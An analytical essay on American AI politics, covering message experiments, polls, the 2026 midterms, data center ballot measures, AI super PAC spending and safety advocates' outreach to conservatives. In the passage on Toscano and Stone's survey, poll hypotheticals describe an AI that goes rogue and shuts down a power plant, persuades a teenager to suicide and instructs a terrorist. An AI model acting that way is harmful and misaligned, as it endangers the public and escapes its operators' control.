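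Compared with the background email, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, 134 would have responded to a story. The difference between stories and expert information was too small to show that either worked better. Offices responded as readily to messages about ethics as to messages about economic competition, and Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that this was true regardless of party.

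This is encouraging for a cross-party campaign because it suggests that Republican offices will open a message about an injustice as readily as one about China. But opening a message doesn't commit an office to anything, and the experiment didn't measure votes. It also took place a year before ChatGPT came out and before Trump had told Republicans where he stood on state AI laws. Legislators responded more in states that had not yet passed AI laws, and by 2025 states were considering more than a thousand AI bills, so a similar email might now get less attention.

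### Policy packages

A coalition has to combine several demands in one proposal, and one partner's demand could put off the other's supporters. Some evidence on this comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, in which people in seven countries chose between invented proposals. Making safety the aim raised a proposal's chances of being chosen by about the same amount, within around 1 percentage point, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules and whether the rules were national or international. Each of those two features had roughly a quarter of the effect of safety. Advocates could therefore give way on who writes the rules without losing most of a safety proposal's appeal.

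Americans in the study preferred to have government rather than technology firms make the rules, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. That could help partners who disagree about a treaty, since a national safety law wouldn't disappoint most voters. Because the study used an economic measure of ideology, it can't show whether Republicans and Democrats would choose differently.

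Respondents who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly. The researchers randomized the proposals but not the fears, and people who fear AI may differ from others in many ways, so this result doesn't show that frightening people about AI would increase their support for safety rules.

Many respondents probably had no firm opinion. They chose whichever proposal came first 56 percent of the time, against 44 percent for the other, a gap about as large as the one between safety and innovation. This doesn't distort the averages, because the features appeared equally often in both positions. The proposals left out details that might have led people to firmer opinions, such as the cost of a rule or the name of a politician who supported it. The experiment also didn't cover children's use of chatbots, companies' liability or preemption,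 the subjects that American legislators were arguing about.

### Party cues

A signal from a party leader might move people more than a headline or a story. Zaller's theory predicts that voters will divide once their leaders do. Many voters haven't yet connected AI with either party. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various policies better than Trump, 24 percent said "about the same" for AI regulation, the highest share for any policy. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies, also describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan.

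In a direct test of party cues, researchers would show everyone the same AI bill and tell one randomly chosen group that Trump supports it, another that he opposes it, and a third nothing about him. The sample should include people with and without degrees in both parties. Trump's attacks on guardrails in September 2026 were a rough substitute for such a test. Republican support for regulation held up in the following weeks, but Republicans weren't randomly assigned to hear him.

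People's opinions may also depend on whether they are thinking about their class or their culture. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment that asks people to reflect on an economic group they belong to, on a cultural group, or on neither. They then say which AI policies they support and divide $100 among four organizations working on different consequences of AI. The experiment could help show whether a Republican warehouse worker who thinks of himself as a worker wants different rules from one who thinks of himself as a Christian. The registration includes no results, and with at most 800 participants the study will probably miss small differences between groups.

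### Message tests by advocacy groups

Some of the tests most useful to a campaigner come from groups that want a particular answer. These groups choose the wording and decide what to publish, so their results warrant more caution than those of academic experiments.

#### Candidates and AI

The Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 people nationally and in six states, five of them Republican. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes an experiment in which respondents considered a candidate for their district. The candidate was randomly assigned a party and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data centers' power supply. Respondents said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

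Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own party's voters. Republican-leaning voters' reactions to preemption depended on where they lived. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost favor with both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters. In the states where he did worst, Republican-leaning voters favored such candidates, which contradicts Toscano and Stone's claim that no pro-AI position wins votes for anyone. Democrats strongly opposed candidates who wanted faster permits, while Republicans nationally were close to neutral.

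Toscano and Stone advise treating what people say about changing their vote cautiously. Respondents considered a single position, while real voters also know what a candidate thinks about inflation and abortion. The experiment measures how a position on AI changes people's opinion of a candidate, so it isn't quite a test of party cues, in which the candidate changes people's opinion of the position.

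The survey also showed people five statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 percent agreed with Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Thirty-eight percent agreed with a statement about scientific progress by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, 35 percent with one by David Sacks about cutting red tape, and 32 percent with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The pope's statement comes closest to testing a religious message, but few people would object to moral discernment. The results suggest that Hawley's argument appeals to more people than Andreessen's when the speakers are unnamed, though Democrats might like it less if they knew it was his.

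When Toscano and Stone described specific AI disasters, most people wanted the companies penalized, regardless of the disaster's scale. Seventy percent supported major fines or penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69 percent if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Safety advocates and religious conservatives could put all three cases in one liability bill. However, these were ordinary poll questions that didn't mention what such liability might cost.

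#### Jobs, children, weapons and extinction

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI safety policy, worked with Blue State to test 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 1,063 Americans surveyed in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages they might otherwise all call important.

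Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. The three messages about children had unusually similar scores, so wording mattered least for that theme. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among those aged 18 to 24.

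Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They ranked messages against each other, so one would come last even if all of them persuaded people, and the ranking doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did make people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. A few poor messages can also lower a theme's average. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme's average rose to the middle of the scale.

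Participants in the focus groups cared a great deal about their work, but they rarely connected the risk to their jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for campaigns about jobs, because someone who picks a message about layoffs as the most compelling may still not call a legislator. A union could perhaps connect that risk to politics for its members more easily than an AI safety group could.

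Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using everyday concerns to build demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. This approach could damage an alliance if workers conclude that advocates are only using their fears to win support for other goals. A campaign about layoffs would be more credible if its bill included a provision on layoffs.

#### Two polls on the same bill

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, polled Californians twice in 2024 about SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for advanced AI. In July, AIPI (2024) told voters that supporters feared dangerous uses such as cyberattacks, and that opponents accused them of "fear mongering" and worried about red tape. AIPI reported that 57 percent of voters sided with the supporters' arguments and 16 percent with the opponents'. Among those siding with supporters were 69 percent of Democrats and 42 percent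 of Republicans.

The institute then wrote a poll question with an economist who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found supporters ahead by 48 percent to 33, a much smaller lead than in the earlier poll. Support fell to 50 percent among Democrats but rose to 47 percent among Republicans, so the gap between the parties shrank from 27 points to 3. The institute's summary lists Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House speaker, among the bill's critics. If the poll question also named her, some Democrats may have followed her lead. The two polls also had different samples and dates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the wording.

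### Which findings have been repeated

Hoes and Gilardi found in two studies that extinction headlines make people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, although both used the same online panel and the effect was less certain on the ten-point scale. Their evidence against distraction is somewhat weaker, because one of the three experiments had a result in the opposite direction on perceived impact. The evidence that people prefer safety to innovation is broader. Lundgren and Tallberg found this preference in all seven countries, although the results for China and India fell just short of significance. American pollsters have found it in both parties, using several question wordings.

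Messages about protecting children did well in tests by two organizations with different politics and methods. That makes child protection the most promising shared message for religious conservatives and safety advocates, though neither test measured whether the message changed anyone's opinion of AI.

The findings on state legislators, weapons messages among Trump voters and preemption in Republican states each come from a single study. There is even less evidence on class. Apart from Lundgren and Tallberg's comparison of elite respondents with everyone else, published results from these experiments rarely separate people with and without degrees.

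## What the 2026 elections show

Voters in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 chose between whole candidates after months of advertising from both sides, whereas people in an experiment judge one message or invented proposal at a time. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of both chambers, and voters sided against the industry in almost every local vote on data centers. But voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the president, so results that seem to be about AI may have other causes.

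### What voters told the exit polls

The main television networks and the Associated Press share a single exit poll, so similar figures from NBC and CBS don't confirm each other. According to the Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, the research firm SSRS combined about 75,000 interviews conducted by phone, by text and online before Election Day with about 25,000 conducted at polling places in 15 states. Verasight (2026), a survey company, supplied 52,414 of the interviews, and some members of its panel joined through internet advertising rather than random selection. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.6 points for the full sample. That margin accounts only for random sampling error, and people who join online panels may also think differently about AI from people who don't.

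Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in NBC's results called data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major one. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new data center in their community. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the question about the vote for Congress as covering AI and data centers together, so a voter worried about an electricity bill and a voter worried about human extinction could have given the same answer. Two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

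Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Opponents as a whole mostly backed Democrats. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 48 percent of those who opposed local data centers planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). (The survey is probably the UMass Poll, since the article's other figures match that poll's.) Much of the Democratic lead exists because more Democrats than Republicans oppose data centers, so opponents would lean Democratic even if the issue hadn't changed any votes.

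Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, got a very different result on how much AI mattered. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both results can be true, as with the conflicting polls before the election, because a voter can have many major reasons but only one main reason. CBS News (2026) reports that about nine in ten voters in the exit poll called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. Fifty-six percent is low by comparison. The categories also overlap. Christian Britschgi argues in Reason that voters dislike data centers mainly because the centers might raise electricity prices, and a voter with that worry could easily have named the cost of living as their main reason.

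Voters may also agree that an issue was a major factor when they had already decided on other grounds. A voter who had turned against a Republican senator and then saw a dozen advertisements about the senator and data centers had little reason to tell a pollster that the issue didn't matter.

When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centers along with health insurers and drug companies. A newly elected legislator can therefore expect approval for voting to regulate AI, but has little reason to think the issue alone won the seat.

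The exit poll figures below, from ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), also show how class and party were related.

| Group | Share of voters (%) | Voted Democratic (%) | Voted Republican (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 47 | 62 | 36 |
| No college degree | 53 | 47 | 51 |
| White, no college degree | 37 | 37 | 61 |
| Union members | 9 | 60 | 38 |
| Family income under $50,000 | 27 | 56 | 41 |
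| Family income $50,000 to $99,999 | 31 | 53 | 46 |
| Family income $100,000 or more | 42 | 54 | 44 |
| White evangelicals | 17 | 16 | 82 |

Working-class voters narrowly chose Republicans if defined by education, but chose Democrats if defined by income or union membership. Most voters without degrees must also have opposed a local data center, because 76 percent of all voters did, and even if every graduate was opposed, reaching that total would take more than half of the rest. Many of these voters without degrees evidently disliked data centers and still voted for the party whose president was promoting them.

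### Local votes on data centers

Voters usually rejected data centers when they could do so without rejecting their party. Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures, and the side opposed to development won 40. That side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement for extra review of data centers and other developments. Some reports mistakenly describe the 40 wins as restrictions that passed. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction.

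Other counts differ because trackers included different measures and stopped counting at different times. Late on election night, Stateline reported 33 restrictive measures that had passed or were leading, with about a dozen still uncounted. NDTV Profit mentions 43 cities. Sources also disagree about whether the measures were in 10 states or 13, but none reports more than two wins for the industry.

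The majorities were about as large in Republican territory as elsewhere. In Edgewater, Florida, 77 percent of voters approved a ban on new data centers on the same day the state elected a Republican governor. In Alhambra, California, 82 percent approved one, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Ohio, where Republicans had long held the governorship, had about half of the measures. Its voters banned data centers in 11 municipalities and approved other limits in seven. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek webinar that he saw little difference between Democrats' and Republicans' votes in the places that passed restrictions. CBS News found majorities against new data centers in urban, suburban and rural areas of every state it listed.

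These places weren't a random sample of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organized. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the election. People who vote for a local ban also give up little, since the buildings can go up in another county.

It's harder to say how much these votes had to do with AI itself. Few people in the UMass Poll had mentioned distrust of AI when explaining their views on data centers. But CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Distrust of AI may make people less willing to put up with noise or water use, even if they don't give it as a reason. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether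 the facilities would expand surveillance.

### Who spent money, and how much

Four networks of political committees spent heavily in the federal elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, the industry's network, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its largest donors are Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, and others include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

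Public First, which wants stricter rules on frontier developers, also works in both parties. Two former congressmen founded it, Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to Public First's super PACs.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance mainly try to defeat candidates they associate with the AI industry. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, runs Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. According to Gage, the two groups' money comes from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

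| Network | Reported total | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | more than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
| Tomorrow Together | not given | all 6 targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | not given | all 5 targets lost |

Leading the Future had a win rate of 85 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First, but Leading the Future supported many candidates who were almost certain to win. Gage identifies three competitive general elections that Leading the Future chose to enter, and it lost all three. The two targeting networks' 11 victories involved only ten people because both networks opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

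Federal filings show much smaller sums than the groups report. Through November 6, the filings listed $27.9 million from committees on the tech right's side and $44.4 million from the safety and anti-industry side combined. These figures cover independent expenditures, which are spending on messages for or against a named federal candidate without the candidate's involvement. They leave out spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor. They also omit spending on staff, polling and issue advertising, which discusses a policy without asking for a vote. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, can run such advertisements without disclosing its donors, according to HR NEWS (2026). Final reports on the general election weren't due until December 3.

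These omissions could account for the difference, but there is no way to confirm this from the filings. The difference is about $26 million for Leading the Future and at least $19 million for Public First. Public First's is larger if the other two networks' spending is subtracted from the $44.4 million. The filings are better for comparing the two sides because the same rules apply to both. According to the filings, supporters of AI rules outspent their opponents by about $16 million.

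Leading the Future and Public First spent most of their money on primaries. By late October, they had spent $50.7 million on them, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS describes. Both groups were small spenders compared with Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the elections, and the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent $166 million.

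### The Alex Bores primary

The two largest networks fought their most expensive battle over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring from New York's 12th district, and state Assembly member Alex Bores was one of the candidates to replace him. Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. Leading the Future named him its first target.

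It spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First's network spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the source. Bores lost on June 23. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had 39.1 percent, Bores had 35 and Jack Schlossberg had 11.

AI safety donors spent at least $5 million more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him, although journalists have often presented the race as a reformer's defeat by technology money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), for example, write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that Big Tech's money "buried" Bores. Lasher had other advantages, including endorsements from Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points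 out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI rules.

Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. He said that the spending "served to elevate the issue of AI". The margin was four points in a crowded field, so nobody can tell whether he would have done better or worse without the spending.

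The effects on the industry's side are easier to see. OpenAI employees objected strongly to the campaign against Bores, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he wouldn't give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

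Leading the Future's spending showed other state legislators that writing an AI law can bring a multimillion-dollar campaign against them, and Public First's showed that it can bring even more money in support. The race provides little evidence about conservatives or workers without degrees, because Manhattan Democrats decided it.

### Money, data centers or a national swing

A candidate's party predicts the general-election results better than AI money does. Gage names 21 candidates in her account of how the four networks' choices fared. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the correct result for 19 of them. All four Democrats she lists for Public First won, and four of its five Republicans lost.

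The exceptions were Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican senator who won with Public First's support, and Jimmy Gomez of California, a Democratic congressman who lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him. Think Big had endorsed Gomez without spending money on him, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* His defeat is the best evidence that a connection with the AI industry can hurt a candidate, since a national swing to the Democrats can't explain it, but this is one race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

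Plenty of evidence points to a national swing. Trump's approval stood at 38 percent in early exit polls, the lowest for any president at a midterm, and six in ten voters said he was a factor in their vote for the House. Asked to choose one issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that Democrats had the advantage on every issue except immigration, so a lead on AI or data centers wouldn't distinguish those issues from most others. Democrats also beat the polls by at least 2 points in 21 of 27 races for governor and Senate, according to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026). A pattern that broad suggests a national cause, or a fault common to the polls, more than a series of local disputes.

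The South Carolina result doesn't establish that AI decided the race, although it seems at first to be the clearest case. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But the money arrived in the final weeks, when Graham was already in trouble. Her weakness may have attracted the spending, and she might have lost without it or the nickname.

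The argument that data centers moved voters toward the Democrats rests partly on the August survey. Opponents of data centers were more likely to say they intended to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of supporters and opponents, but it can't distinguish people whom data centers pushed toward the Democrats from people who already leaned that way and adopted the party's view of data centers, as Zaller's theory would predict.

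Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records favorable to AI. The figure means little without the share of winning Republicans who had similar records, because if most House Republicans were favorable to AI, most of the losers would be too.

Some evidence points the other way. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats had less to attack them for. Democrats may also have raised the subject more in difficult districts, where they would have received fewer votes anyway.

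At most 6 percent of Republicans can have switched to the Democrats over data centers, because only that share voted for a Democratic House candidate in the exit poll. They make up about 2 percent of all voters. Even if all of them switched for that reason, they would account for only about 4 points of the Democrats' lead of roughly 10. The true share must be far smaller, since some Republicans defect in every election. An effect is more likely among independents, who made up a third of the electorate and voted Democratic by 56 percent to 39. Two thirds of independents in the August survey opposed a local data center.

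A small effect could still have mattered in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown beat Husted by 50 percent to 45. Brown accused Husted in advertisements of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies, and in a campaign memo, Republicans blamed data centers for Husted's difficulties. The Democrats probably won mostly because of the national swing, with opposition to data centers helping them in a few states. AI super PACs probably influenced the general election less than either, because they spent so little on competitive races.

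### Which party owns the issue

Democrats did the most to make data centers a campaign issue. Democratic campaigns and allied outside groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek. That is nearly twice the total that federal filings show for all the AI super PACs. Voters who learned about data centers from television probably heard them described as a Republican failing.

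A Politico poll in July, before most of the campaign, found that attitudes to data centers had become more hostile and more polarized over six months (Long and Blaeser, 2026, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*). After the election, a Hart Research survey found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*). Climate Power, which promoted that result, had an interest in it because it campaigns against the facilities' costs. Republicans had held a slight lead on AI in general in the Times/Siena poll two months earlier, so the Democrats' advantage on data centers may not extend to AI as a whole.

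Some Republican candidates also supported regulating AI or data centers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed in name only, promised a moratorium of her own and beat him. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, also changed his position and lost. Husted sponsored a bill to keep consumers from paying for the power-grid upgrades that data centers need, but Congress didn't pass it. In Florida, Donalds accepted Leading the Future's help but supported state AI rules that its donors opposed, and he won.

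In August, Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Democrats and a growing number of Republican candidates were telling voters roughly the opposite, and the local ballot measures suggest that many Republican voters weren't following Trump.

A Democratic victory on this issue weakens a cross-party alliance. Public First had tried to elect Republicans who favored AI rules, but most of them lost, leaving fewer potential Republican partners. A bill still needs Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate and Democrats held 54 seats the morning after the election, with two races undecided. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made the same point after the election when he told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. He had an interest in making their task sound difficult, but the arithmetic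 is correct. Opponents of a law need to stop it at only one stage, so even a group that loses most of its competitive races can get what it wants.

### The dispute over Anthropic's money

The tech right charges that safety advocates front for large AI companies. This is hardest to dismiss in the case of Public First, since Anthropic may gain if new rules burden its rivals more than itself. HR NEWS describes the contest between the networks as one part of the AI industry against another, and notes that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock-market debut in history. People on the left also have reason to object. In North Carolina's March primary, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. Allam's supporters could fairly say that AI money helped keep her out of Congress.

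Public First Action's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told The New Republic that the group exists to advocate for "public safeguards" and that AI is too important to leave to a few billionaires. His statement doesn't address the complaint, because some of the group's money comes from an AI company and its very rich chief executive.

Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which favors campaign finance reform, gave a more persuasive answer. He would prefer that none of these super PACs existed. But the Supreme Court allows them, and he would rather have some money on the side of regulation than let Leading the Future spend unopposed. His argument justifies accepting the money only as long as it supports rules that people outside Anthropic also want.

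Another reply is that Anthropic gave its money to the nonprofit Public First on the condition that it not go toward elections, according to The Intercept's report as described by HR NEWS. The condition reduces Anthropic's direct role in choosing candidates. But a gift that covers a network's research or lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns, and Amodei himself gave $1 million to the election effort.

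The policies are somewhat reassuring. Public First wants transparency requirements for frontier companies and controls on exports of advanced chips, and it opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards. The transparency requirements would bind Anthropic too, though they might burden it less than its rivals. Foushee later introduced a bill with two other Democrats to prevent mass unemployment caused by AI, an issue that matters more to workers than to most AI companies.

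The money could still divide the groups that want regulation. Guardrails Alliance hopes to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, voters may not distinguish between money from OpenAI's president and money from Anthropic, and a union could find it embarrassing to campaign beside Public First. Guardrails Alliance has a milder version of the same problem, because some of its donors work in the AI industry. Public First could best answer its critics by backing a rule that Anthropic opposes.

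## AI safety advocates and conservatives: accounts from those involved

Public First also spent money on persuasion outside the election campaigns. In July 2026 its nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). AI safety advocates have to make a special effort to reach conservatives because so few advocates are conservative.

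The usual evidence for that gap comes from AE Studio, a technology company that researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists surveyed in 2024. Four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative, less than 2 percent of the combined sample. About 55 percent of the researchers and 80 percent of the effective altruists were progressive. Both groups also gave little weight to tradition on a questionnaire about moral values. Their views on liberty varied more, but the researchers tended to value it, so a libertarian may find them easier to talk to than a pastor would.

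AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so advocates who don't read those sites had little chance of taking part. The researchers in the sample did technical work, which leaves out many people who lobby and organize. A commenter on *Key takeaways* who had larger surveys disputed the finding that effective altruists ranked animal welfare above AI risk, so the sample may have been unusual in other ways too. But it would have to be very unusual to have missed a large number of conservatives. Nobody seems to have published a newer survey, so it is unclear whether the outreach of 2025 and 2026 has changed the figure.

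### Pitching alignment to Republicans

In the months before the 2024 election, AE Studio staff tried to reach Republicans by meeting senior congressional aides, think tank researchers and representatives of the House task force on AI. They first explained how AI models work and how little anyone understands about what happens inside them, and discussed policy only later. The staff say their listeners were often briefly alarmed, then started proposing solutions themselves.

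The staff described their arguments to fellow advocates that November. For people who value inherited institutions, they presented humanity's survival as the most basic thing to conserve. For those interested in defense, they cited Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who urged "thinking the unthinkable" about nuclear war. They told Republicans who worry about China that an AI outside anyone's control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one, and that American laboratories were poorly protected against theft. For lawmakers who dislike regulation, they proposed research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with few new rules. The hope of a "negative alignment tax" might win over investors such as Andreessen. The term refers to safety techniques that also make a system more capable, so that companies would want to use them anyway.

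Some of the arguments were aimed at the advocates, many of whom disliked Trump. One was that he had spoken of very powerful AI as frightening, and another was that Elon Musk, who understood the danger, would have influence over him. Trump's attacks on "doomers" two years later make these arguments look too hopeful.

It's hard to judge how well the pitch worked, because AE Studio named no bill or vote that the pitch changed. The company also had an interest in the research program, since it does that kind of research, as it acknowledged. A more serious problem is that the staff told Republicans that alignment didn't require slowing AI down, while roughly two thirds of the alignment researchers in their own survey seemed to support slowing or pausing it. A senator who accepted the pitch might feel misled when the next advocate asked for a halt.

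The argument about China can also lead to conclusions most advocates don't want. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supports testing of frontier models, but only if it is voluntary. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, the institute's director for AI says that the country "must achieve complete AI dominance".

One reader objected that AE Studio had never mentioned Christianity, and asked how many ordinary conservatives its staff had talked to. The staff answered that they were trying to persuade policymakers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. That is a reasonable answer for a lobbyist, but a Republican legislator who votes against the president on AI needs supporters at home, and many of them will be churchgoers unfamiliar with Herman Kahn.

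### The National Conservatism Conference

In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller spoke about AI risks at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, is one of the few conservatives who have long worked with AI safety advocates. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including staff from the Trump administration. Miller published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

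Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent little time on extinction because he had found that it did not worry many people. He asked his audience to imagine that the AI companies got what they wanted. Their AI tutors, he said, would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area. Machines would take every job, so husbands would no longer support their families and every child would depend on the state. Young people who grew up with artificial partners would find real ones disappointing. Developers who had given up on God would worship what they had built. He also compared AI systems to immigrants who would multiply without ever assimilating, an argument that most progressives in a coalition would find offensive.

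He wanted regulation and treaties to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide, and he wanted people to shun its developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He answered the objection that China would go ahead anyway by saying that both countries were racing toward the same cliff, so each would gain by stopping. That answers the objection only if Chinese leaders also believe the danger is real.

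Other speakers were hostile to AI for their own reasons. Hawley spoke about unemployment, and others about censorship and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Bannon said in his closing remarks that AI might have great benefits but that nobody understood how bad it could get. Some speakers thought AI could be useful under proper control. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers but found little support. Miller told him from the audience that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatives.

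Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies gave the most useful speech for a cross-party coalition. He said that unions had long experience of confronting new technology and that conservatives should learn from it instead of treating unions as an obstacle to progress. He thought Trump would be remembered as one of the greatest presidents if he could bring the right and the unions together. He also complained that people arguing for fast AI development were asking families to sacrifice their children's happiness to beat China. The speech didn't commit any conservative group to supporting a labor law, but it gave unions a reason to talk to conservatives.

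Miller considered his talk a success because it brought him good questions and interviews with conservative media. The reaction was less friendly on LessWrong, where AI safety researchers have debated for years. Kaj Sotala, a regular contributor, had expected to like a talk that appealed to conservatives in their own language. But Miller had listed rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among the people who worship superintelligence. Sotala thought listeners would now ignore those who had done the most work on AI safety. Miller answered that much technical safety work only makes AI companies look responsible, and that moral stigma is the strongest weapon available.

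Sotala had the stronger case on the facts. Some rationalists do work for AI companies, but Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist, wants the same halt that Miller does. A conservative who believed Miller's speech would distrust a group that includes some of his closest allies. But Miller had reason to complain that people who prided themselves on intellectual honesty had condemned his speech before reading it.

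Another commenter doubted that the alliance would last. He argued that many conservatives seemed to object mainly to "woke" AI, and that a company could satisfy them with a chatbot that shared their politics but was no safer. He also worried that most of them were so loyal to Trump that they could abandon the alliance if he told them to. He would have trusted the Catholic Church more as an ally. Miller asked him how many Trump supporters he had talked to about AI.

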